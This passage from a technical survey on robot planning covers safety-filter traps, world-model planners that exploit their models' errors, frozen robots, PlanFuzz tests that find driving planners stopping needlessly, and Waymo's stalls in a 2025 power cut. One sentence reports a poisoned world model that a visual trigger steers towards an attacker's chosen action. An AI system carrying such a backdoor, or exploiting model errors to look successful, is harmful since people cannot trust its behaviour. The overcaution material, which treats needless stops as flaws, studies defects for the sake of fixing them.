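Mestres and colleagues proved that, for programs with the same good properties as Robinson's, the command is still continuous and at least one path exists from every state. Each state also has its own L for comparisons with its neighbours, although L can grow without limit across states. In Robinson's example, raising x₂ from zero to e changes u₄ by at most about √(e/2). An adversary who falsifies x₂ by 0.0001 can therefore change u₄ by about 0.007, which is 70 times the error but still small.

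According to the same paper, a filter's safety is guaranteed only if the controller is locally Lipschitz. But when the command is continuous and α(h) = ch, the barrier inequality alone gives the lower bound h(0)e^(−ct) on h along every path that the equations allow. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there, though its exact path may be unpredictable.

Many simple filters avoid the problem. The quadratic program gives a locally Lipschitz command if it has only one decision variable and some value of that variable satisfies every constraint strictly. A filter with a single barrier function has the same property if its inequality can always hold strictly. Losing strict feasibility is more serious than Robinson's example, because the command can then jump or even grow without limit as the state changes slightly.

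### Changing the gains

The easiest settings to change in a filter are h and α, but changing them doesn't remove a trap. Mestres and colleagues (2025) showed that the equilibria stay in the same place for every valid choice of h and α, and that their stability is the same for a large class of choices. In the pillar example, c affects how the robot approaches the surface but not how it moves along it.

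Whether the robot gets trapped also depends on the nominal controller. If the velocity in the example is (−5x, −y) instead of (−x, −5y), the robot moves along the surface at the rate sin(t)(15 + 4cos(t)), which always carries it away from (4, 0). This removes the trap without changing the two convergence rates, 1 and 5. Mestres and colleagues proved that, for round obstacles and planar linear systems with two independent commands, any two convergence rates can be achieved both with gains that create a trap and with gains that leave only a saddle.

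An adversary can restore the trap by moving the pillar to (0, 3). Equal gains (q = 1) prevent traps at round obstacles in any position, but a long, flat pallet can still trap the robot, as it can in a potential field.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) automates the tuning by training the nominal controller together with its filter. With a round obstacle, the initial controller left the robot stuck at a stable equilibrium from a region of starting positions. After training, every simulated path reached the goal. The paths suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best possible outcome with a linear nominal controller.

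### Adding a preference for progress

Another approach adds a requirement to make progress towards the goal to the quadratic program. A *control Lyapunov function* V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, where some command can always reduce it. The program minimises ‖u‖² + pw², subject to the barrier inequality and a second constraint that V must fall at a set rate, minus an allowance w. The allowance is necessary because V may have to rise for a while as the robot avoids an obstacle. A larger weight p penalises use of the allowance more heavily.

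The allowance can also make the robot stop in open space. In an example from Tan and Dimarogonas, the robot's state changes at the rate x + u, so it drifts away from the goal unless the command u opposes the drift. With V = ½‖x‖² and V required to decrease at a rate equal to its own value, the robot stops √(2/p) from the goal, which is 1 metre for p = 2 and 10 centimetres for p = 200. In another of their examples, a small p removed the unwanted equilibria from the interior of the safe set, but the robot then got stuck on the boundary.

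The repair starts from a nominal controller that already reduces V fast enough everywhere, and uses the program only to correct that controller's commands. This eliminates every unwanted equilibrium in the interior and makes the goal locally stable, with almost no extra computation, but the designer needs to know a suitable V. Equilibria also remain where the nominal motion pushes the robot against an obstacle. For example, with an obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), a robot can still get stuck at (0, 6) for any value of p.

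Reis and colleagues use a controller that rotates V around the goal while the robot moves, with an extra constraint that prevents the slope of V from lining up with the slope of h near the obstacle. In the pillar example, this would turn the pull towards the goal slightly to one side, so the robot would slide round. They prove that no boundary equilibria remain, and all their simulated paths reached the goal.

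This requires an additional state to store the rotation and another constraint in the program. The proof assumes that the robot can move in every direction, that h is convex and that V is not perfectly round. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume rather than prove that the enlarged program has a solution. The ring argument still applies because the rotation always starts at the same value. If the motion is continuous, there must still be starting positions from which the robot fails to reach the goal, even though it no longer comes to rest on the obstacle. The simulations may have missed these positions because they are rare.

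Reis and Aguiar later proposed gradually changing the shape of V until it is compatible with the obstacles, meaning that the goal is the only stable equilibrium. Their method covers quadratic V and h, and either linear systems or robots that stand still at zero command. They also criticise an earlier repair that frees a stuck robot by perturbing the filter's constraints. A plain filter's equilibria lie on the boundary of the safe set, and the perturbation can push a robot there out of the set.

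### Keeping the filter inactive, or choosing a side

A filter that never changes a command cannot create a trap. Mestres and colleagues show that a filter never changes a command if the safe set consists of all states where V is below some limit and the nominal controller always reduces V. In the pillar example, this safe set could be a disc around the goal that just touches the pillar. The disc's radius is only 2 metres, so the robot could not start on the far side of the pillar, where it would need the filter. For linear systems, *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a nominal controller that keeps the filter inactive and guarantees safety and convergence.

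To get every robot past an obstacle, the designer has to give up continuity and break the ring somewhere. A controller can do this by storing its choice of side, as some MPC controllers do. Tan and Dimarogonas leave combining such controllers with barrier functions to future work. In the pillar example, a planner could send the robot first to a waypoint at (3, 2) and then to the goal. The nominal velocity at (4, 0) would then point partly along the surface, and the robot would slide round the pillar. The filter would still prevent collisions, but reaching the goal would depend on the planner's choice of waypoints.

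## Planners that exploit errors in learned models

The safety filters in the previous section rely on known equations of motion. A robot that uses a camera to push a rope into shape usually has no such equations, so researchers train a world model on recordings of past movements. A planner then searches for the actions with the lowest cost predicted by the model. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. The search favours both, so the planner exploits the model's errors as an adversary would, even when nobody is attacking the robot.

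### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 300 plans with the same true cost, and the model's error on each is independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is then the one with the largest error in its favour. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the expected size of that error. For n plans it is s times

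n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For 300 plans this comes to about 2.9s. The model is right on average about any plan picked in advance, but it underestimates the winner's cost by 2.9s on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions, where choosing among just three equally good options already leads to an expected disappointment of 0.85s.

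The error is harmless in this example because all the plans are equally good, but it can lead to bad choices when the worse plans are also harder to predict. Suppose one plan resembles the training data and has a true cost of 5, which the model predicts correctly. The other plans are unlike anything in the data, and each has a true cost of 7 and a prediction error with a standard deviation of 1. Searching more of these plans makes the planner more likely to choose wrongly. With three of them, it wrongly prefers one about 7% of the time. With 300, the lowest predicted cost among them is about 4.1, and the planner chooses wrongly 99.9% of the time.

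Suppose the plans' true costs have standard deviation t and the model's errors have standard deviation s. If one plan's predicted cost is lower than another's by 1, its true cost is lower by t²/(t² + s²) on average. This fraction is 80% when t is twice s, and 50% when they are equal. As a search narrows to similar plans, t shrinks and errors determine more of the remaining choices.

### Three ways to search a world model

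The world models in this section are *latent*. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and the model predicts how an action changes it. The designer supplies an image of the goal, and the planner chooses actions to minimise the squared distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of that image (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*).

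The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) searches by repeated sampling. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes a typical version, in which a plan for one task consists of 50 numbers:

1. Start with a mean and a spread for each number.
2. Draw 300 random plans and use the model to predict where each one ends.
3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Reset each number's mean and spread to those of the 30 survivors.
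5. Repeat from step 2, often for 30 iterations, then return the mean as the plan.

If the plans in one iteration had equal true costs, the model would underestimate the costs of the 30 surviving plans by about 1.75s on average. A learned model tends to make similar errors on similar plans, so the planner draws its next samples from a region where predicted costs are already too low.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) averages the samples instead of keeping the best ones. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) gives the steps:

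1. Draw random plans around the current one.
2. Predict the cost L of each.
3. Give each plan a weight proportional to exp(−(L − L_min)/λ), where L_min is the lowest cost and λ is a setting called the temperature.
4. Use the weighted average of the plans.

With a temperature of λ = 1, plans with costs of 1, 2 and 5 receive 72%, 27% and 1% of the weight. If the model wrongly predicts a cost of 0 for the third plan, its share rises to 67%. A higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly, which limits the influence of one wrong prediction but also the influence of a plan that is actually better.

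*Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes how MPPI runs inside the usual MPC loop. An early version in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) also samples some plans around zero rather than the previous plan, so the controller can start afresh after a large disturbance.

*Gradient-based planning* applies gradient descent to the actions instead of waypoints. It starts with random actions, predicts the final state and repeatedly adjusts every action to lower the predicted cost. This is possible because neural networks are differentiable.

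In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, gradient planning took 100 steps with one prediction each, whereas CEM evaluated 9,000 plans. Like trajectory optimisation, gradient planning can get stuck in local minima. It can also follow the gradient into regions where the model is wrong.

### More search, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. After every iteration of the planner, they ran its current plan in a simulator, always from the same starting state. They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it does not.

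In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, CEM's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. With LeWM, the success rate fell less, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

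The *adversarial rate* is the percentage of problems solved at any iteration for which the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 problems (82% of the total), but its final plan failed on 64 of them, an adversarial rate of 52%. Its final plans solved only 39% of all the problems.

In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven included all three models and both the CEM and MPPI planners. In the other six, the final plan failed on at most 8% of such problems.

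Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate plans from single iterations on Wall to see how much model error affected the selection. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was present in their true costs. By iteration 20 only 44% was, so CEM was then choosing plans mostly on model error.

Earlier work had described CEM as fairly robust to such errors. On PointMaze, where a ball has to cross a maze, Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and true cost for CEM, while the gap for gradient planning kept growing. Tian and colleagues also found CEM robust on this task, where CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. This robustness does not extend to Wall.

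Planners can also fail because they search too little. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested an improved version of CEM that returns the best-scoring plan from any iteration. On 96 problems, it raised the number solved from 62 to 71 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 78 with JEPA-WM, even though returning the best-scoring plan should make it more prone to selecting errors. A diagnostic test attributed 19 of the remaining 25 failures with DINO-WM, and 14 of the remaining 18 with JEPA-WM, to the search rather than to the model's scores. A designer therefore needs to know whether a planner's failures come from the search or the scores before deciding to search more or less.

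### Why the model's own scores miss bad plans

A natural remedy is to reject plans whose predictions look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans. They evaluated each by the probability that a random failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a random working one. This probability is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
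| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best other novelty score | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three use only the model's prediction, which the planner has already optimised to look like an arrival at the goal. For all but one adversarial plan on Wall, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image is.

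Standard measures of accuracy can also miss the problem. When Tian and colleagues recomputed some internal statistics of the LeWM model for TwoRoom, the model's error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. Checking whether the model ranks plans correctly is more relevant, but *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a rank correlation summarises all the candidates, while CEM acts only on those with low predicted costs. A model could rank most of 300 plans well and still misjudge the 30 that CEM keeps.

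### Faulty position labels on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so its predicted position changes by only half the distance the agent actually moves. A planner that relied on the predicted position alone would use 10 units of action to reach a goal 10 units away, and the agent would travel 20.

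Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original labels had little effect, with success at 0.42 on a subset of 50 problems. A mistake in one dataset therefore explains part of the large decline on Wall. But the mistake had not shown up in the model's validation error, and CEM also stopped solving 16% of the problems it had solved on Cube and 47% of those it had solved on Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to reach a target.

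An attacker can also plant such errors. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that whenever a trigger appears in the camera image, a poisoned world model can steer the planner towards an action the attacker chose.

### Reading the actions back

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts. If the predicted states show a small movement but the plan contains large actions, something is wrong. The check works as follows:

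1. Train a small second network on real recordings to work out, from two consecutive latent states, what the robot did between them.
2. During planning, apply this network to each pair of consecutive predicted states.
3. Compare its answers with the planned actions, and call the average squared difference r.
4. Add a multiple of r to the plan's predicted cost.

The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, so the second network cannot recover each action. For example, moving right and then up can end in the same place as moving up and then right. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, a network could predict this sum almost perfectly, but its predictions of the separate actions were no better than always guessing their average.

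The penalty can steer the planner away from a bad plan without identifying it with certainty. The weighted gap in r between the bad plan and a working one only has to exceed the bad plan's mistaken advantage in predicted cost. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a difference r of 0.9, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and an r of 0.1. With a weight of 1, their totals are 1.1 and 0.6, so the planner now picks the working plan.

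The table shows success rates for the seven combinations with high adversarial rates. The robot executed a single plan without replanning.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
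| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The gain on Reacher was small, probably because the arm's movement depends on more than the sum of its joint torques. With CEM, the check added only 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. It also did better than stopping CEM early, which reached at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube.

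The check can lower the success rate of a planner that already works well. With JEPA-WM on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems.

The check also does not eliminate exploitation, because the planner now searches for low values of the combined cost. On Wall, the final plan still lost 10% of the solved problems, and doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered the success rate from 0.76 to 0.65.

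### Limiting actions and comparing several models

A simpler repair is to clip every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, clipping raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, it left the adversarial rate at 16%, because only 3% of the actions were outside the range. The harmful plans combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70, so it must have made some problems harder to solve at any iteration.

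An *ensemble* consists of several models trained for the same task, and the planner penalises plans on which they disagree. With five predictors, this raised success on Wall to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. Disagreement reveals errors that differ between models, but five models trained on the same faulty labels could all predict the same wrong position.

A planner can also search a smaller set of plans. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) does this by replacing raw actions with learned skills, which are short patterns of movement. With these skills, drawing 9,000 plans and taking the best, without repeated refitting, was among the most successful methods on three of the tasks. This may be because plans built from familiar movements give the search fewer errors to exploit, though the experiment did not measure exploitation.

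### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Another approach is to correct the model where the planner goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for gradient-based planning with DINO-WM.

The first method runs the planner, executes its plans in a simulator and retrains the model on the simulated outcomes. This should fill the gaps in the training data that the planner exploits. The second method, *adversarial world modelling*, does not need a simulator. It slightly changes the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state despite the changes.

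| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Trained on planner's trajectories | Trained on adversarial trajectories | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories did not help on PushT or Wall. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the predicted cost, which stayed as rugged as before. Each retraining corrects the errors the planner found, but a rugged cost has many other misleading minima nearby. Adversarial training smoothed the predicted cost and brought it closer to the true cost. Gradient planning could then match or beat CEM on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

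Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so the lead over CEM on PointMaze amounts to three problems. The training makes small changes to the model's inputs and teaches it to predict the same result. If the changes are too large, the model may learn to ignore differences that matter, and large changes to the latent states did reduce success on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues had not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

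### Blocking gradients through states

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner instead of the model. Its planner, GRASP, adjusts the states along the path directly, together with the actions, and penalises any mismatch between each state and the model's prediction from the previous one. This avoids the poor conditioning that comes from passing gradients through a long chain of predictions.

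However, it also lets the optimiser exploit the model's errors by changing the states. Psenka and colleagues took three states far from the goal and found tiny changes that made the model predict arrival at the goal in one step, with no action. Similarly, changing a few pixels in an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

GRASP therefore ignores each prediction's gradient with respect to the input state and uses only the gradient with respect to the action. To keep the plan moving towards the goal, its objective penalises the distance between each predicted state and the goal. GRASP also adds random noise to the states, and every 100 steps it briefly runs ordinary gradient planning through the whole chain of predictions.

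On PushT with a horizon of 40, blocking the state gradients raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%. Without the periodic ordinary steps, the success rate was 1.6%. Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable cost can ignore the state gradients completely and still ensure that every minimum is a path that is physically consistent under the model.

In these figures, a plan is successful if it reaches the goal *in the learned model*. They show that GRASP finds consistent solutions more often, but a plan that exploits the model through its actions would also count as a success. The figures are therefore not comparable with the results for the round-trip check or adversarial training, which come from executing plans in a simulator.

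### How much replanning helps

Replanning lets a robot observe where a bad plan has taken it and try again. On Wall, the standard procedure for DINO-WM stops each search after 10 iterations, before CEM's plans deteriorate. With this procedure, Tian and colleagues found that the first plan solved 54% of the problems and a second plan raised the total to 88%. With the round-trip check, the figures were 66% and 89%, so the check saved time but hardly changed the final result.

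Replanning helped much less on Cube, where it raised CEM's success from 0.64 to 0.70. The check reached 0.79 with a single plan and 0.81 with replanning. An arm that drops the cube far from its target may face a harder problem than before, whereas an agent that enters the wrong room can walk back.

Replanning more often does not stop a planner from exploiting model errors. Agrawal and colleagues let the robot replan ten times and apply only the first action of each plan, but gradient planning with the original model solved only 42% of the Reacher problems. Model predictive control can tolerate small model errors, but each new search uses the same model and can find the same errors again.

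### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

Shortening the horizon leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how short the horizon must be. The paper compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. It calls a model exploitable if some policy performs better than another in the model but worse in reality.

It proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can adjust its policy freely. If a policy's value in the model and its true value do not always increase in the same directions, some small change to the policy raises its value in the model but lowers its true value. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order, and cases where all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. The theorem does not show that a planner will find such a change,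 or that the loss in true value will be large.

The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality can disagree by more than a tolerance ε. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome of an action and the true one. For ε = 1, the formula for the longest safe horizon simplifies to

H = 1 + 1/√δ.

A model with an error δ of 1% is safe for 11 steps, and 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. This is a worst-case guarantee for systems with finitely many states, so a particular model may be safe for much longer. The guarantee is of little use for a deterministic model, because a single wrong prediction, however small the miss, makes δ equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to two steps.

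A planner with such a short horizon is nearly greedy again. Psenka and colleagues show that a successful path in the PushT task may first have to move away from the goal, and a planner that looks only a step or two ahead would reject that path.

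## Driving planners that stop for harmless objects

The planners in the previous section failed because their models made bad plans look good. Driving software can make the opposite mistake and treat a safe road as dangerous. The car then stops and may never start again. A safety filter can halt a robot this way, and so can a planner without a filter if its own rules for judging danger are too strict.

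### Three layers and a fixed margin

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual driving planner as having three layers. *Route planning* chooses the roads to the destination. *Behavioural planning* decides what to do at each moment, such as cruise, stop, change lanes or cross a junction. *Local planning* turns that decision into an exact path. If the behavioural layer decides to stop, the local layer computes a smooth stop, even on an empty road.

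When Wan and colleagues wrote, the behavioural layer in industrial systems generally consisted of hand-written rules. One such rule checks whether the lane is wide enough. It adds a fixed safety margin m to every object and treats the lane as blocked if

g − 2m < c,

where g is the gap between the objects on either side and c is the width of the vehicle.

Suppose boxes stand on both sides of a warehouse aisle, 1.2 metres apart, and a cart is 0.8 metres wide. The cart could drive through with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. But if the rule requires a margin of 30 centimetres on each side, only 0.6 metres remains for the cart, so the aisle counts as blocked. If there is no other route, the cart waits indefinitely for the stationary boxes to move.

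### The frozen robot problem

People are harder to plan around than boxes because the planner has to predict their movements. When the surroundings become too complex, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a workable path typically exists (Trautman and Krause, 2010, *Unfreezing the robot*).

The simplest explanation is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a person half a metre wide walks down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and the planner's estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres a second. After three seconds, the region that contains the person's body with 95% probability covers the whole width of the corridor. A planner that avoids this region finds no way past, so it ranks standing still as the best option.

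Better predictions would help in this case, but Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the reasoning:

1. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk. The best plan is then the cheapest path through the space they leave free.
2. Each extra person on the same floor leaves less free space, so the cost of the best path rises.
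3. Uncertainty spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor, which can only raise the cost further.

In a dense enough crowd, even a perfect forecast therefore leaves no acceptable path. For example, if four people walk side by side down the corridor with gaps of 50 centimetres between them, a robot 60 centimetres wide does not fit, although two of them would only have to move 10 centimetres further apart to let it through. Better forecasts therefore cannot cure freezing in dense crowds, though Trautman accepts that reducing uncertainty works when the crowd is sparse.

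Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with separate predictions for each person and the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

for every pair and every time step, where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two of them would be in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and almost 1 at 3h. The most probable combinations are those in which everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own part of the best one. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always make way for the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

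The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. Excessive caution can therefore cause danger as well as delay. Trautman describes one run in which a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

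An adversary could exploit the cooperative planner by refusing to move. Trautman's robot is designed to detect this as it approaches, because its observations gradually outweigh its prediction that the person will cooperate. It is then meant to go round the person, which it can do only if there is enough space.

Freezing is still a problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes worst-case planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. Planners that rely on predictions are less cautious, but their collision checks can fail when someone behaves in a way the model does not cover. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze too. Some newer ones predict where the robot is likely to get stuck and avoid those areas.

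Robots can also freeze when there is no crowd. *StochSIPP* (2026) studies routes with gates that may be open or blocked at a given time. When every route contained an uncertain gate, the conservative planners in the comparison returned no plan. The paper's method lets the robot check nearby gates before it moves and plans a response to each result.

### How PlanFuzz decides that a stop is unjustified

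Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for harmless situations in which a driving planner stops or gives up a necessary manoeuvre. They assumed an attacker who can only introduce ordinary objects and road users, not tamper with the car's software or sensors.

A car that stops for something in its path is behaving correctly, so the tool needs a rule for recognising an unjustified stop. Wan and colleagues call this rule a *planning invariant*. It specifies a driving scenario, conditions that make every added object harmless, and what the planner must then do. For following a lane, the rule is that if every object is harmless, the car must not stop. The conditions come from common driving norms:

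- A stationary object must be completely outside the lanes that the car plans to use.
- Another vehicle must be following the car or keeping to a different lane.
- A pedestrian must be off the road and show no intention of entering it.

PlanFuzz then searches for a counterexample:

1. It takes a moment from a recording of normal driving and adds random objects.
2. It moves any object that breaks the conditions to a permitted position.
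3. It runs the planner's code and measures how close the planner came to a wrong decision.
4. It keeps the closest cases, changes and recombines their objects, and repeats.

The measurement in the third step is necessary because the planner's final decision gives the search little guidance. In the aisle example, the planner would let the cart through whether the rule left 30 centimetres to spare or only 2, but the second case is much closer to a stop. PlanFuzz reads margins like these from inside the program. It calculates the distance to the wrong decision from the number of code branches that separate the current run from that decision and how far the numbers compared at those branches are from changing the result.

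### Nine flaws in three planners

The study tested two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware (one version). The starting scenes came from 40 simulated drives in eight scenarios, including lane changes, junctions and parking. The number of scenes is 11,912 in the paper's introduction but 28,789 in its evaluation section.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, of which eight could keep the car from reaching its destination.

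| Situation | Flaws in Apollo | Flaws in Autoware | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 1 | 2 | Permanent stop (2), emergency stop (1) |
| Changing lanes or borrowing the oncoming lane | 3 | 0 | Permanent stop (2), lane change never made (1) |
| Crossing a junction | 3 | 0 | Permanent stop (3) |

PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when random sampling replaced its distance measure. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. These comparisons used starting scenes from which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so they probably overstate its advantage on new scenes.

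Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator running the complete driving software. In one case, the car was still stopped on a clear road after about 30 minutes, and they confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also recorded sensor data from a real car with a human driver and fed it to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, but the planner never controlled the real car.

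The method needs the planner's source code, so outsiders cannot use it on a company's private software. The main search also gave each planner perfect information about the objects, so sensing errors could not have caused the failures, but their effects remain untested. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, the newest version at the time, but all the software versions are now old, and the results do not show how today's robotaxis behave.

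They checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms. That result depends on accepting the planning invariants, which are partly a matter of judgement. A careful human driver might also wait a few seconds for someone standing beside a crossing, but would not wait forever.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the later Apollo 7.0 and counted it as a fault if the car collided, failed to move or didn't complete its journey. They found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 root causes. They wrote patches for four of these causes, which removed the faults with no apparent side effects. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which generates tests for Autoware from crash reports, also counts it as a fault if the car fails to start or reach its destination.

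### Why smaller margins are a risky fix

Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws to a likely programming error, which a patch could fix. Three come from leaving too much space around stationary objects or moving vehicles. The other five come from overcautious rules for judging what other road users intend to do, including one that makes the car wait for a parked bicycle as if it were about to cross the junction.

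These eight are harder to fix because a margin that causes needless stops may also prevent collisions. In the aisle example, reducing the margin from 30 to 20 centimetres would let the cart through. But suppose the cart's distance from a box has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the cart aims to pass the box at exactly the margin, it would touch the box about once in 740 passes with a 30-centimetre margin and once in 44 with a 20-centimetre margin.

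Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the vehicle's speed. If driving slowly halved its error, the cart would touch a box about once in 32,000 passes at 20 centimetres. They left designing such margins to future work, because a suitable margin also depends on the vehicle's size and the road conditions. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, though the planner would still need a safe way to continue afterwards.

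Stopping is also less safe on a road than in a warehouse. Wan and colleagues warn that an unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision, and that a stationary car can force other drivers into the oncoming lane.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Fortune (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Videos showed some taxis stopped before junctions and others in the middle, where traffic had to swerve around them.

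Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

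A check that works in a small power cut can fail in a large one, even if each request is reasonable on its own, because the cars share a limited number of staff. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, there is hardly any delay. If 25 arrive each minute, 300 are waiting after an hour, and the next car has to wait 15 minutes.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

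Waymo attributed the stalls to its confirmation procedure and did not mention safety margins around objects, so the stalls are not an example of the flaws PlanFuzz found. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and would adapt the confirmation procedure to the current size of its fleet.

Robotaxis can stop for reasons other than excessive caution. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours.

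Waymo's cars have also shown too little caution. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, reports that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Earlier that month, California regulators had banned the cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock.

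## How counterexamples are searched for

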